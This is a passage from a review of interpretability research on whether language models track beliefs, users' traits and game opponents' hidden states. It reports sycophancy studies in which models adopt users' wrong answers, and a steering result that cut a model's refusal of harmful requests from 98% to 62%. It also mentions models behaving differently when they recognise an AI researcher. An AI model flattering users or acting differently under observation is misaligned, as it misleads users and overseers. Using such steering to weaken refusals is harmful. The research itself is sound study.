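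The brain-imaging result also has a rival explanation. In *False belief vs. false photographs*, Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) found that photograph stories place heavy demands on working memory, which could itself lower activity in that region. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) gave 11 patients closely matched video versions of both tasks, and those who failed the belief task also failed the photograph task. Researchers therefore still dispute whether people have belief-specific machinery.

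### Three tasks with one structure

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, brought the photograph task to language models and added a version in computer code. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers. A typical set of prompts looks like this:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob drives it to Juniper Lane, either while she watches or after she has gone. Where would Alice go to find it?
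- **Photograph:** A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Code:** A Python program creates a list called `a`, defines `b` from it, and then changes one element of `a`. What is that element in `b`?

The answer to the code question depends on how the program defines `b`. The line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps the old value. The line `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, or alias, so `b` has the new value. In all three tasks, something either keeps its old content or reflects a change.

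The researchers patched the output of one head at a time, at the last token, from one version of the prompt into another. In some pairs, the two prompts had the same correct answer but differed in whether the belief was outdated. Suppose that in the first story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it, so she would go to Elm Avenue. In the second, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice watches, so she would also go to Elm Avenue. If a head carries the information that the belief is outdated, patching it from the first story into the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, which is wrong for both stories, whereas patching a head that carries only the answer would change nothing.

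Other pairs changed the answer but kept the status of the belief the same. Together, the two kinds of pair distinguish heads that detect an outdated representation from heads that fetch the answer.

### What a logit measures

The researchers measured each effect in logits. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a possible next token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. For two answers A and B with logits f(A) and f(B), the ratio of their probabilities is

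P(A) / P(B) = e^(f(A) − f(B))

Raising the difference by one logit therefore makes A about 2.7 times as likely relative to B as it was before, and raising it by five makes A about 148 times as likely. A head's score is the change that patching it causes in this difference:

s = [f*(predicted) − f*(correct)] − [f(predicted) − f(correct)]

Here f and f* are the logits before and after patching. "Correct" is the right answer to the prompt that receives the patch, and "predicted" is the answer that should gain if the head carries the information in question. In the belief stories, the head with the largest effect on whether a belief counted as outdated scored about 5.4.

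### Heads that detect and heads that fetch

In the belief task, the main group of heads that detect outdated representations, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence heads, is in layers 29–35, and the main group that retrieves the answer is in layers 36–46. Across the model's heads, the effect of changing the status correlated only weakly with the effect of changing the answer (r = 0.21). When the researchers changed both at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (r = 0.98).

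They then compared tasks. The table shows how closely the pattern of effects over all 1,920 heads in one task matched the pattern in another:

| Tasks compared | Detecting an outdated representation | Fetching the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The retrieval heads are clearly general. Their pattern in the belief task also correlated at 0.91 with their pattern in stories with no belief or photograph, followed only by a question about where something was. The divergence heads' pattern for beliefs was closer to their pattern for Python variables than to the one for photographs, which is hard to explain if the model uses a memorised template for stories about people who leave the room.

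A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 40% of the variation between heads unexplained, so some heads could matter more for beliefs than for photographs. In Gemma-2-27B, detection also occurred in earlier layers than retrieval, and the detection heads for beliefs and photographs also overlapped. The researchers didn't run the steering experiments, described next, on Gemma-2-27B.

### Steering beliefs with directions from code

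Two tasks could use the same heads for different purposes. To test whether the heads carry the same signal in each, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 divergence heads from the belief task. For each head h and task, they took the difference d_h between its average output on prompts with a current representation and on prompts with an outdated one. They then added the direction from a source task S to the head's output on prompts from a target task T:

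z_h′ = z_h + α s ‖d_h^T‖ (d_h^S / ‖d_h^S‖)

The vector's direction comes from the source task and its length from the target task. The sign s is +1 for prompts with an outdated representation and −1 for the rest, so that α = 1 always pushes towards the opposite status.

On belief prompts, directions from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits towards the alternative, compared with 20.9 for directions from beliefs and 15.6 for directions from code. These figures are the excess over random directions of the same length. Applying the right directions to the wrong heads had an effect of less than one logit. The photograph directions did slightly better than the belief directions, even though the belief directions had the advantage of being tested on the same prompts they were fitted to.

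The transfer was weaker in other combinations. This table expresses each effect as a percentage of what the task's own directions achieved:

| Prompts | Directions from beliefs | From photographs | From code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The tasks share a signal, but each also has a component specific to it. Part of the asymmetry may arise because the researchers selected the heads for their effect on beliefs.

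A shift of 20.9 logits makes the alternative about a billion times as likely relative to the correct answer, but it may not change the model's answer, because the original preference for the correct answer may be stronger still. In a related experiment, the larger of two shifts reduced accuracy less. The researchers subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the residual stream just before the retrieval heads in layers 42–46. On false-belief stories, this moved the answer by 13.5 logits, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as with a random direction. On true-belief stories, adding the difference moved the answer by 5.4 logits, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%.

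The same edit redirected the retrieval heads' attention. On false-belief stories, they attended mostly to the truck's old location before the edit and more to its current location afterward. To test whether this affected the answer, the researchers kept the edit but restored the heads' original queries. That undid 21% of the shift in the answer on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers. The signal evidently changes the answer partly by changing where later heads retrieve it from and partly in some other way.

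### "Outdated", "earlier" or "separate"?

In every task, the old value appears in the text before the new one. A signal that meant "use the earlier value" would therefore have the same effects as one that meant "this is outdated". Sahin and colleagues tested a version of this concern with short programs in which the word that supplied the answer was always at the same position. Patching the heads had 89–99% of the effect it had without this matching. But the old value still came before the new one in each program, so the control doesn't rule out a signal about order. A test using stories that describe events out of order would distinguish the two signals.

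Another experiment used questions about list elements that had never changed, so the copy and the original still agreed on the answer. The divergence heads' outputs still differed between copies and aliases, and once the researchers accounted for this, whether the element had changed made no significant difference. The heads may therefore signal that `b` is a separate record rather than that its content is old. This evidence is weaker because the outputs varied more with the element's position than between copies and aliases.

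If the signal does mean "separate record", it would be somewhat closer to what belief tracking requires, because Alice has her own belief about the food truck even when that belief is correct.

Perner's objection also applies to a Python copy, which, like a photograph, preserves an earlier state and doesn't represent the present one. The signpost would be a better control than either, but Sahin and colleagues didn't include it.

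### A value slot and a router

Steele and colleagues looked for the difference between belief and reality by keeping the text fixed and changing the question. In a typical prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The two statements appear in random order, so the model can't get the answers right by always picking the earlier or later colour.

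The researchers used a trained form of partial patching, like the one in the lookback study, to find a small set of directions that controls the answer. They found what they call a value slot at the position of the colour word. Replacing its content with the content from a prompt about a red cup changes "blue" to "red". They trained the patch on questions about Anna's belief and applied it to questions about reality, and vice versa. Averaged over these two transfers, the patch kept 95% of its original effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. Patching a random set of directions had almost no effect.

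The slot therefore holds "blue" in the same way whether the cup is really blue or Anna only thinks so. This isn't very surprising, because "blue" is the same word in both sentences. The more useful finding is that the tested mechanism doesn't use some information that a probe can decode. In the tuned 7B version of Qwen2.5, a linear probe on the colour word distinguished with 100% accuracy between the sentence about Anna and the one about reality, but the directions that control the answer did not reflect that difference.

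The important difference is at the end of the question, where a second set of directions, the router, selects which colour the model reports. To test whether the router carries a colour itself, the researchers took its content from a text about a different object in a different colour, such as one in which somebody believes a hat is green. They patched it into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with the real colour, red. The answer should change to "green" if the patch carried a colour, or to "blue", the believed colour of the cup, if it selected a point of view. It changed to "blue" every time, and a patch for reality worked equally well in the other direction.

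Belief and reality have separate routers. Patching along one router's directions had less than 30% of the effect on the other's question. The researchers set this 30% limit before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The two sets of directions are also nearly perpendicular.

One control failed. Patching the belief router into a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. The researchers trace this to activations slightly outside the model's normal range, the kind of problem that Grant and colleagues warn about. An ablation avoids it because it copies nothing in. The researchers ran the model normally and deleted the part of the activations that lay along the router's directions:

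| Model | Correct about belief | Correct about reality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 96% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Deleting the same number of random directions had little effect. Without the right router, the models tended to give the colour that answered the other question. This is odd for reality, because all the models usually gave the real colour when the question was just "The cup is". Reality may be the default answer, but the model evidently still needs a signal to select it.

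### Inferring the belief

Anna's belief is stated outright, so the model only has to look it up. In other prompts, the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw reversed the answer in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for the 14B version and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. The researchers changed the text rather than the activations, so the result shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw, but not where the model works it out.

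Inferred and stated beliefs largely share a slot. In the base versions of Qwen and Mistral, a patch trained on one kind kept 74–97% of its effect when applied to the other. The researchers suggest that a lookback computes what Carol saw and writes the result to the slot a stated belief would occupy.

### What changes between 3 and 7 billion parameters

The ability to infer Carol's belief depends on model size. Steele and colleagues tested three models with about 3 billion parameters and three with about 7 billion. Guessing between the two colours would score 50%. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. Pythia-2.8B mostly repeated the last colour, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. All three larger models answered accurately in either order. Qwen was the only family tested at both sizes, so differences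 between model families could explain some of the gap.

Part of the change depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, the 3B Qwen model also reached 87%, this time regardless of order. When the text stated both the belief and the reality, the examples raised the 7B model's accuracy to 95% but didn't help the 3B model keep the two apart. The 3B model instead picked up a strategy that depended on the order of the sentences.

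A model can also have the ability to work out second-order beliefs without displaying it. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 9% of questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, while the instruction-tuned version correctly answered 94%. But the base model scored 99% when a prompt led it through two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that sensitivity to what a character knows increased gradually with model size. However, a character's false belief affected people's answers considerably more than the models' answers, and no model fully accounted for the effect in people.

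### Do the two findings conflict?

Sahin and colleagues, who found a mechanism that beliefs share with photographs and code, always asked about Alice's belief and varied whether it was outdated. Steele and colleagues, who found separate selectors for belief and reality, kept the beliefs the same and varied whether the question was about Anna or the world. The findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. If Alice watches the truck move, a selector for her point of view should still be active when the question is about her, but the divergence heads should not mark her belief as outdated.

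"Separate from reality" also doesn't mean "reserved for minds". In a companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether the router for one kind of context works for others. A cup might be blue in reality but green in a painting, green yesterday, green if things were different or green according to Alice. The researchers trained patches on one kind of context, applied them to another, and scored the result as

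transfer = (effect on the other context − effect of random directions) / (effect on its own context − effect of random directions)

The average was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Belief differed from the hypothetical context no more than other kinds of context differed from each other. The selector that separates Anna's belief from reality is therefore largely the same one that separates a painting from reality. Models too small to reliably infer what Carol believes also have this selector, which suggests that inference is harder than selection.

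Each of these prompts contained only two colours, one real and one not, so a direction that meant "give the colour that isn't the real one" would work for beliefs, paintings and memories alike. When the researchers contrasted two unreal contexts, such as what Alice believes now and what she used to believe, the model used a separate router for each, and neither router affected answers about the other context. So models can make finer distinctions than "real" and "unreal" when the text requires them.

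The general selector and the divergence signal could be related, since both favour a value other than the current real one. Both groups used versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so it would be fairly easy to test whether the directions that Sahin and colleagues found in code switch an answer from reality to Anna's belief.

### What would count as belief-specific

Neither study rules out a belief-specific representation somewhere else in the model. A convincing one would meet four conditions:

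1. It is present when a character has a belief, true or false, and absent for matched photographs, signs and variables.
2. It distinguishes between characters, so that Alice's belief and Bob's can differ.
3. Changing it changes whatever follows from the belief, such as where Alice goes and what surprises her, but not where the truck is or what a photograph shows.
4. Removing it does more damage to answers about beliefs than to equally difficult answers about photographs.

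The divergence heads don't meet the first condition, because they respond to whether the belief is out of date, which they should ignore. Sahin and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite in the human temporoparietal junction, where activity reflected what a person believed whether or not it was true. In their own stories, they asked about one character at a time, so they couldn't test the second condition. The identifiers in the lookback study do distinguish Bob from Carla, but the model may attach such identifiers to any noun in a list, and no one has shown otherwise.

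A more direct search would subtract activity on one task from activity on the other, as the brain-imaging studies did. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes such a contrast for language models, with ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. With so few stories, units could stand out because the belief stories contain people and the photograph stories don't. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) has another control of this type, a printed bus timetable that is out of date because one bus now leaves an hour later.

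### Whether general parts are enough

It is not surprising that false-belief tasks rely on general mechanisms. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, points out that a specialised mechanism could never be enough to pass such a task, because children also need language, working memory and other general abilities. The dispute is over whether they also need a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds.

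There is a good argument that a model may not need a mechanism specific to minds to track beliefs. If it records what Alice saw, selects her record when someone asks about her, and updates that record when she learns something new, it would be tracking her beliefs, even if it used the same parts to track what a photograph shows. On this view, the parts have to respond to the right things, and the reversal of the answer about Carol is evidence that they do in simple stories.

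If a model uses some of the same parts to represent beliefs and to process programs, an intervention meant to change the beliefs it attributes to Alice may also change how it processes a program. Intervening on the belief directions had this effect to a moderate extent.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. For them, a theory of mind is a causal model, not necessarily like the human one, of how beliefs and desires together produce behaviour. It should apply to situations that look different but have the same logic, and its predictions should agree with its explanations.

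In their first test, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked GPT-4o which one he would open, for all 243 combinations of what he believes, what he likes and what is really there. Its answers agreed best with a rule-based planner that used beliefs, desires and costs. The box is the right answer in 85% of cases, because Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the basket contains something he likes and the box doesn't. GPT-4o's answers still matched the full planner better than they matched a rule of always choosing the box.

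The second test used the same logic but replaced the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. If GPT-4o were using one general model, its predictions in the two settings should have matched closely, but they correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from actions instead, the correlations were 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

The last test compared GPT-4o's explanations with its own predictions. Suppose it predicts that Jason will cross the room if he likes only oranges and thinks the box contains only apples. If it then learns that Jason likes only oranges and did cross the room, it should infer that he probably thinks the box contains only apples. The general rule is

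P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a | m, n) × P(m)

where m is the mental state to infer, a is the action and n is the other mental states. GPT-4o's inferences didn't follow this rule closely. They also fell short on an easier test, which only required that the inferred state would lead GPT-4o to predict the action that Jason took.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a theory of mind. Their results show that its answers were inconsistent, but don't establish their claim that its predictions and explanations were unrelated, since the two could be related without agreeing almost perfectly. An 85-minute wait may also be a greater burden than a 50-step walk, so even a consistent reasoner might give somewhat different probabilities in the two settings. They tested only one model, from May 2024, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

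Their standard doesn't depend on whether the machinery is specific to minds. A causal model of Alice needs the same representation of her belief to feed into everything the model concludes about her. Such a causal model could consist entirely of general parts, and a part that responded only to beliefs could still give inconsistent answers.

An experiment in the companion paper by Steele and colleagues suggests that this can't be taken for granted, although it involved no beliefs. Qwen2.5-3B was given an object's colour and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. One patch always changed the model's answer about the colour but never its answer about who would get the object. Another always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the first patch also changed the recipient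 in 49% of cases. If beliefs work the same way, an intervention could change a model's answer about where Alice thinks the truck is without changing its prediction of where she will go.

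## What a chatbot encodes about its user

Unlike Alice in the food truck example, a chatbot's user reads the model's answers and replies to them. A good answer often depends on who is asking. A child and a chemist who ask how soap works, for instance, need different explanations. No narrator describes the user, so the chatbot usually has only the user's own messages to go on.

Unlike the writer of a story, researchers can rarely be sure what a real user believes or wants, or even the user's age. They have mostly probed for traits such as age and gender, which, like a partner's speed in Overcooked, are neither beliefs nor goals. Two users of the same age can disagree about the facts and want opposite things.

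### Four traits and two kinds of probe

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. To get conversations with known labels, they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model write 13,900. For example, they told the model that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this.

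The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. For the reading probes, they added the start of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at its last word. For the control probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model replies. The reading probes were 94–98% accurate on held-out conversations, and the control probes were 91–96% accurate. The control probes' scores are better evidence of what the model encodes unprompted, because the text added for the reading probes prompts the model to state the trait.

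Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, but accuracy would rise with depth even if the probes detected only words. Each probe reads a single position, and information about the other words reaches that position only through attention, layer by layer.

The activations revealed more about the user than the chatbot's answers did. When the researchers asked it directly for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one example, its middle layers favoured the right answer, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

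### How much the wording gives away

Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only short sequences of words and letters, with no language model involved. This table compares its accuracy with that of the probes:

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Wording alone | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
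| Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's | 88% | 76% | not tested | 90% |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the wording-only score, and every control probe scores below it. The user's messages alone reveal almost as much as the whole conversation. Because the difference is so small, Garg compares the raw scores instead of the share of that difference each probe recovers.

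The last row shows that the classifier does worse on conversations written by a different model. Garg concludes that it had partly learned the writing style of the model that produced its training text. However, a gender classifier both trained and tested on Llama's conversations scored only 77%, so gender seems harder to label in those conversations whatever the training data.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies can't establish whether the chatbot has an internal model of its user. The writers were told to make each trait show, so the wording revealed it. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording doesn't give the trait away. An easier first step would be to train the activation probes on GPT-3.5's conversations and test them on Llama's. If they scored well above 76% for gender, they would be detecting something that the word patterns don't capture.

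In one of two tests on text by real people, the probes had to identify the gender of 3,044 Reddit users from five comments each, without further training. The reading probe scored 85% and the control probe 70%, where chance is 50%. This is promising, but the researchers don't report how well a classifier that uses only wording transfers to the same comments.

In the other, 19 people chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed what the model appeared to encode about them. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. But a dashboard that labeled everyone a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all the participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

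### What steering adds

Steering provides a different kind of evidence, because a classifier that uses only wording cannot change what a chatbot says. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering towards opposite values of the trait, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the values, which it would get right half the time by guessing. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the trait, when the steering used the control probes' directions, and for 80–93% when it used the reading probes' directions.

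Steering the chatbot's representation of the user had some surprising effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered the representation towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights. A participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary.

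These results show that the directions affect the answers in the way their labels imply, but not that the directions represent the user. A direction that stood for budget travel in general could also produce the cheaper itinerary, and one that stood for words associated with women could lead the chatbot to suggest dresses. Viegas (2024), who co-wrote the dashboard study, raised this problem in a talk. The probe labels someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, but it may be detecting an attribute of the words rather than the person.

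Other people's traits would provide a simple check of whether these representations are specific to the user. "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce" is little evidence of the user's wealth, so a probe for the user's wealth should respond much less to it than to "I own a Rolls-Royce." Likewise, steering the chatbot's representation of the user's age should change the hobbies it suggests for the user, but not those it suggests for the user's grandfather.

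In the user study, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man who had not mentioned his gender, while the dashboard showed him as female. The researchers saw several such cases, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched how the chatbot was treating them. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that users' true traits may be the wrong labels for studying what the chatbot encodes.

### A user vector for thirteen attributes

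*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the model's own answers as labels. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on about 58,000 texts, roughly half from real chats and half from a collection of adversarial prompts. The labels cover 13 user attributes, including gender, income, emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial.

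Their method has four steps:

1. One copy of the model reads a conversation, and the researchers save its hidden state h at the last token.
2. A trained matrix A compresses this state from 4,096 numbers to 128, which form the user vector v = Ah.
3. A second copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user. Another trained matrix, B, adds the vector to its activations: h̃ = h₂ + Bv, where h₂ is the second copy's own hidden state.
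4. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, until the second copy gives the answers that the model gives after reading the whole conversation.

The researchers then trained probes on the user vectors to predict the model's answers about the user. They also steered the model from one answer towards another, for instance from "male" to "female", and counted how often its answer flipped. They compared the user vector with the full hidden state and with random vectors:

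| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score (macro F1), user vector | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Probe score, full hidden state | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Probe score, random vectors | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Answers flipped, user vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Answers flipped, full hidden state | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Answers flipped, random direction | 13% | 27% | 15% |

The probe scores show that much of the information behind the model's answers about the user is available before anyone asks. But random vectors are a very low baseline, and Holmov and colleagues, unlike Garg, don't report a score based on wording alone. A classifier that counted words might predict the model's answers about as well as the probes do.

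The steering results also need some discounting. Training had already adjusted B to change the second copy's answers to these same questions, but the directions from the full hidden state were not trained this way. The user vector's advantage therefore shows that B learned where to write, but is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the information. Steering also changed answers about attributes it wasn't meant to affect. It flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the intended attribute and an average of 37% of its answers about the other 12.

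Probes trained on artificial users can perform poorly on natural conversations. The researchers trained probes on prompts that stated an attribute outright, such as "I don't have much money." These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more prompts of that kind, but only 0.39–0.43 on the natural conversations, not far above the random baseline. The dashboard study's role-played conversations were longer and often less blunt, so its probes may transfer better, as the Reddit test suggests.

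All three models are small, but larger ones also respond to who the user seems to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, for example by reporting lower confidence about their own behaviour. This evidence comes from the models' answers and doesn't show how they encode the user's identity.

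### What the user says they believe

The best evidence about users' beliefs comes from research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models then chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise made almost no difference, but models agreed more with opinions phrased as "I believe" than as "they believe".

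In Llama-3.1-8B, the preference for the user's answer emerged around layers 16–19. Copying activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced agreement with the user, and copying in the other direction increased it. However, the researchers copied activations in the last of the model's 32 layers, where they almost directly determine the answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether those activations represent the user's opinion or the model's own choice of answer.

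Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the user's opinion from the model's retrieval of an answer in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They took science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They then copied the final token's activations, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, so that the correct letter changed. In the control, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion evidently reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

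A small group of early attention heads carries information about the answer the user suggested. Probes on these heads could decode that answer, but could decode the correct answer only weakly, if at all. Removing a few of the heads eliminated most of the model's agreement with the user's suggestions and barely affected its accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

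The heads do more than copy a letter or a word. In one test, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", which expresses doubt but doesn't suggest an alternative, only four of the ten were the same. Some of the others appeared to work by suppressing the model's original answer.

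This internal signal matches what the user says and changes what the chatbot does. Decoding it adds little by itself, since the opinion is already in the prompt, but the patching and removal show that the model uses the signal. It is less clear whether the signal represents the user's belief. The heads might respond in the same way to any suggested answer, including a friend's answer that the user thinks is wrong. If they encode the user's view, removing them should also make the chatbot worse at answering "Which option do I think is right?"

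The opinion is also stated outright, like Anna's belief about the cup. None of these experiments tests whether a chatbot infers a belief that the user hasn't expressed, such as the misconception behind a confused question.

Other sycophancy probes test whether the chatbot itself is agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) is unusual in comparing such probes with the text alone. It reports that the probes did better than the text by 15.2 percentage points in Llama-8B but worse by 8.7 in Falcon-H1R. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, didn't check whether their probes were detecting replies that simply echo the user. Even a perfect probe of this kind would not show whether the chatbot separately represents what the user believes.

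### What the user wants

The attribute closest to a goal in these studies is what Holmov and colleagues call user intent, which is either benign or adversarial. Llama-3.1-8B normally refused 98% of their harmful requests. Steering it towards benign intent lowered this to 62%, while steering along random directions or changing the user's apparent gender lowered it only to 87%. The requests stayed the same, so something about the intent direction affects whether the model refuses.

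The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were nearly parallel (average cosine similarity 0.91, where 1 means identical). The model may therefore have one general signal for how threatening a conversation seems, rather than a separate representation of intent. Much of the training text consisted of adversarial prompts, so the benign-intent direction could also reflect how harmful a request sounds, regardless of what the user plans to do with the answer. Comparing identical requests from users with different purposes, such as a locksmith and a burglar asking about the same lock, would help separate these possibilities.

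Researchers know very little about whether chatbots encode more specific goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models a person's plan and asks them to name the person's hidden goals, but it evaluates their answers, not their activations. Testing the activations would require reliable labels, which are hard to get because real users often leave their goals unstated. When users do state their goals, a probe could recover them from the wording alone.

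## Language models inferring an opponent's strategy, card or role

A player's cards, role and strategy are easier to label than a chatbot user's goals, because the software that runs the game records them. Inferring them also helps a language model score well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for such hidden facts, then compared what could be decoded with what the models said and how they played.

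### Three games and their hidden facts

In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The prompt listed the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent played A. The researchers generated the past moves at random, including the model's own, so the model chose only the next one. The model could not influence its opponent, whereas influence over a partner seemed to help Overcooked agents encode that partner's speed.

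The second game is a larger version of Kuhn poker, which normally has two players, three cards and one round of betting. Here, three players each receive one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds. Among players who haven't folded, the highest card wins. The hidden fact is an opponent's card.

The Chameleon is a party game, played here with four players. Three of them see a secret word, such as "industrial revolution", while the chameleon sees only a list of 16 candidates. Each player gives a one-word clue, such as "steam", and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote or guesses the word. The chameleon therefore has to infer the secret word, while the other players have to infer who the chameleon is.

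"Belief" here has its game-theoretic meaning of a player's probability distribution over something it can't see. This belief is the model's own, unlike the beliefs it attributes to characters in the stories about Sally and Noor. In the repeated games, it is about an opponent's trait, much like a partner's speed in Overcooked, and in poker it is about a card. A model could infer from heavy betting that an opponent holds a 19 without representing what that opponent thinks about anyone else's card.

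### What the probes decode and what the models say

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave its move. They call the probes' outputs internal beliefs. To get verbal beliefs, they gave the model the same game and asked it about the hidden fact directly.

The researchers tested five targets: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the secret word, the chameleon's identity and the game's Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it depends on the game's payoffs rather than on a particular opponent. Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal ones for every target except the secret word. The candidate words change from game to game, so the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for the secret word and instead measured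 how closely the activations matched the model's own vector for each candidate.

The comparison favours the probes, which trained on up to 2,600 labelled games, while the models answered without any practice. Suppose the opponent has moved once and played A. A simple tally suggests that it always plays A. But the researchers drew the strategies uniformly, so after n plays of A in N moves, the expected probability of A is

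(n + 1) / (N + 2)

which is 67% after that single move. A probe can learn this caution from its training data, but the prompt never tells the model how the strategies were drawn. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore be better calibration, not knowledge that the model fails to put into words.

For Llama, the researchers also trained a linear predictor on the raw game record, including the payoffs and past moves. It predicted the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, nearly as accurately as the probe did. It scored at chance on the equilibrium and on which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did much better on both. They conclude that Llama had already computed something about these two targets.

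That is a reasonable conclusion, but as in the landmark task, a linear predictor is a weak baseline because it can't multiply its inputs, which both targets require. A short program could calculate both targets from the record. The probes' advantage shows that Llama had done part of this calculation, but it doesn't show that the activations contained information that couldn't be worked out from the record.

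### More steps, less accuracy

To make the inference harder, the researchers told the models that the opponent was one of two types and varied the description:

- **One step:** The prompt gives each type's strategy, and the model has to see which fits the past moves better.
- **Two steps:** Each type has one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, so the model has to keep separate records.
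- **Three steps:** The prompt gives only each type's payoffs, so the model first has to work out the equilibrium strategy for each.

With one step, probes on the larger models identified the type with over 75% accuracy. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it fell further or levelled off, sometimes close to the 50% expected by chance. Nonlinear probes showed the same decline, so it probably didn't happen just because the information became harder to read linearly. The versions also differ in how well the past moves distinguish the types, and the researchers don't report how often a perfect reasoner would identify the type correctly.

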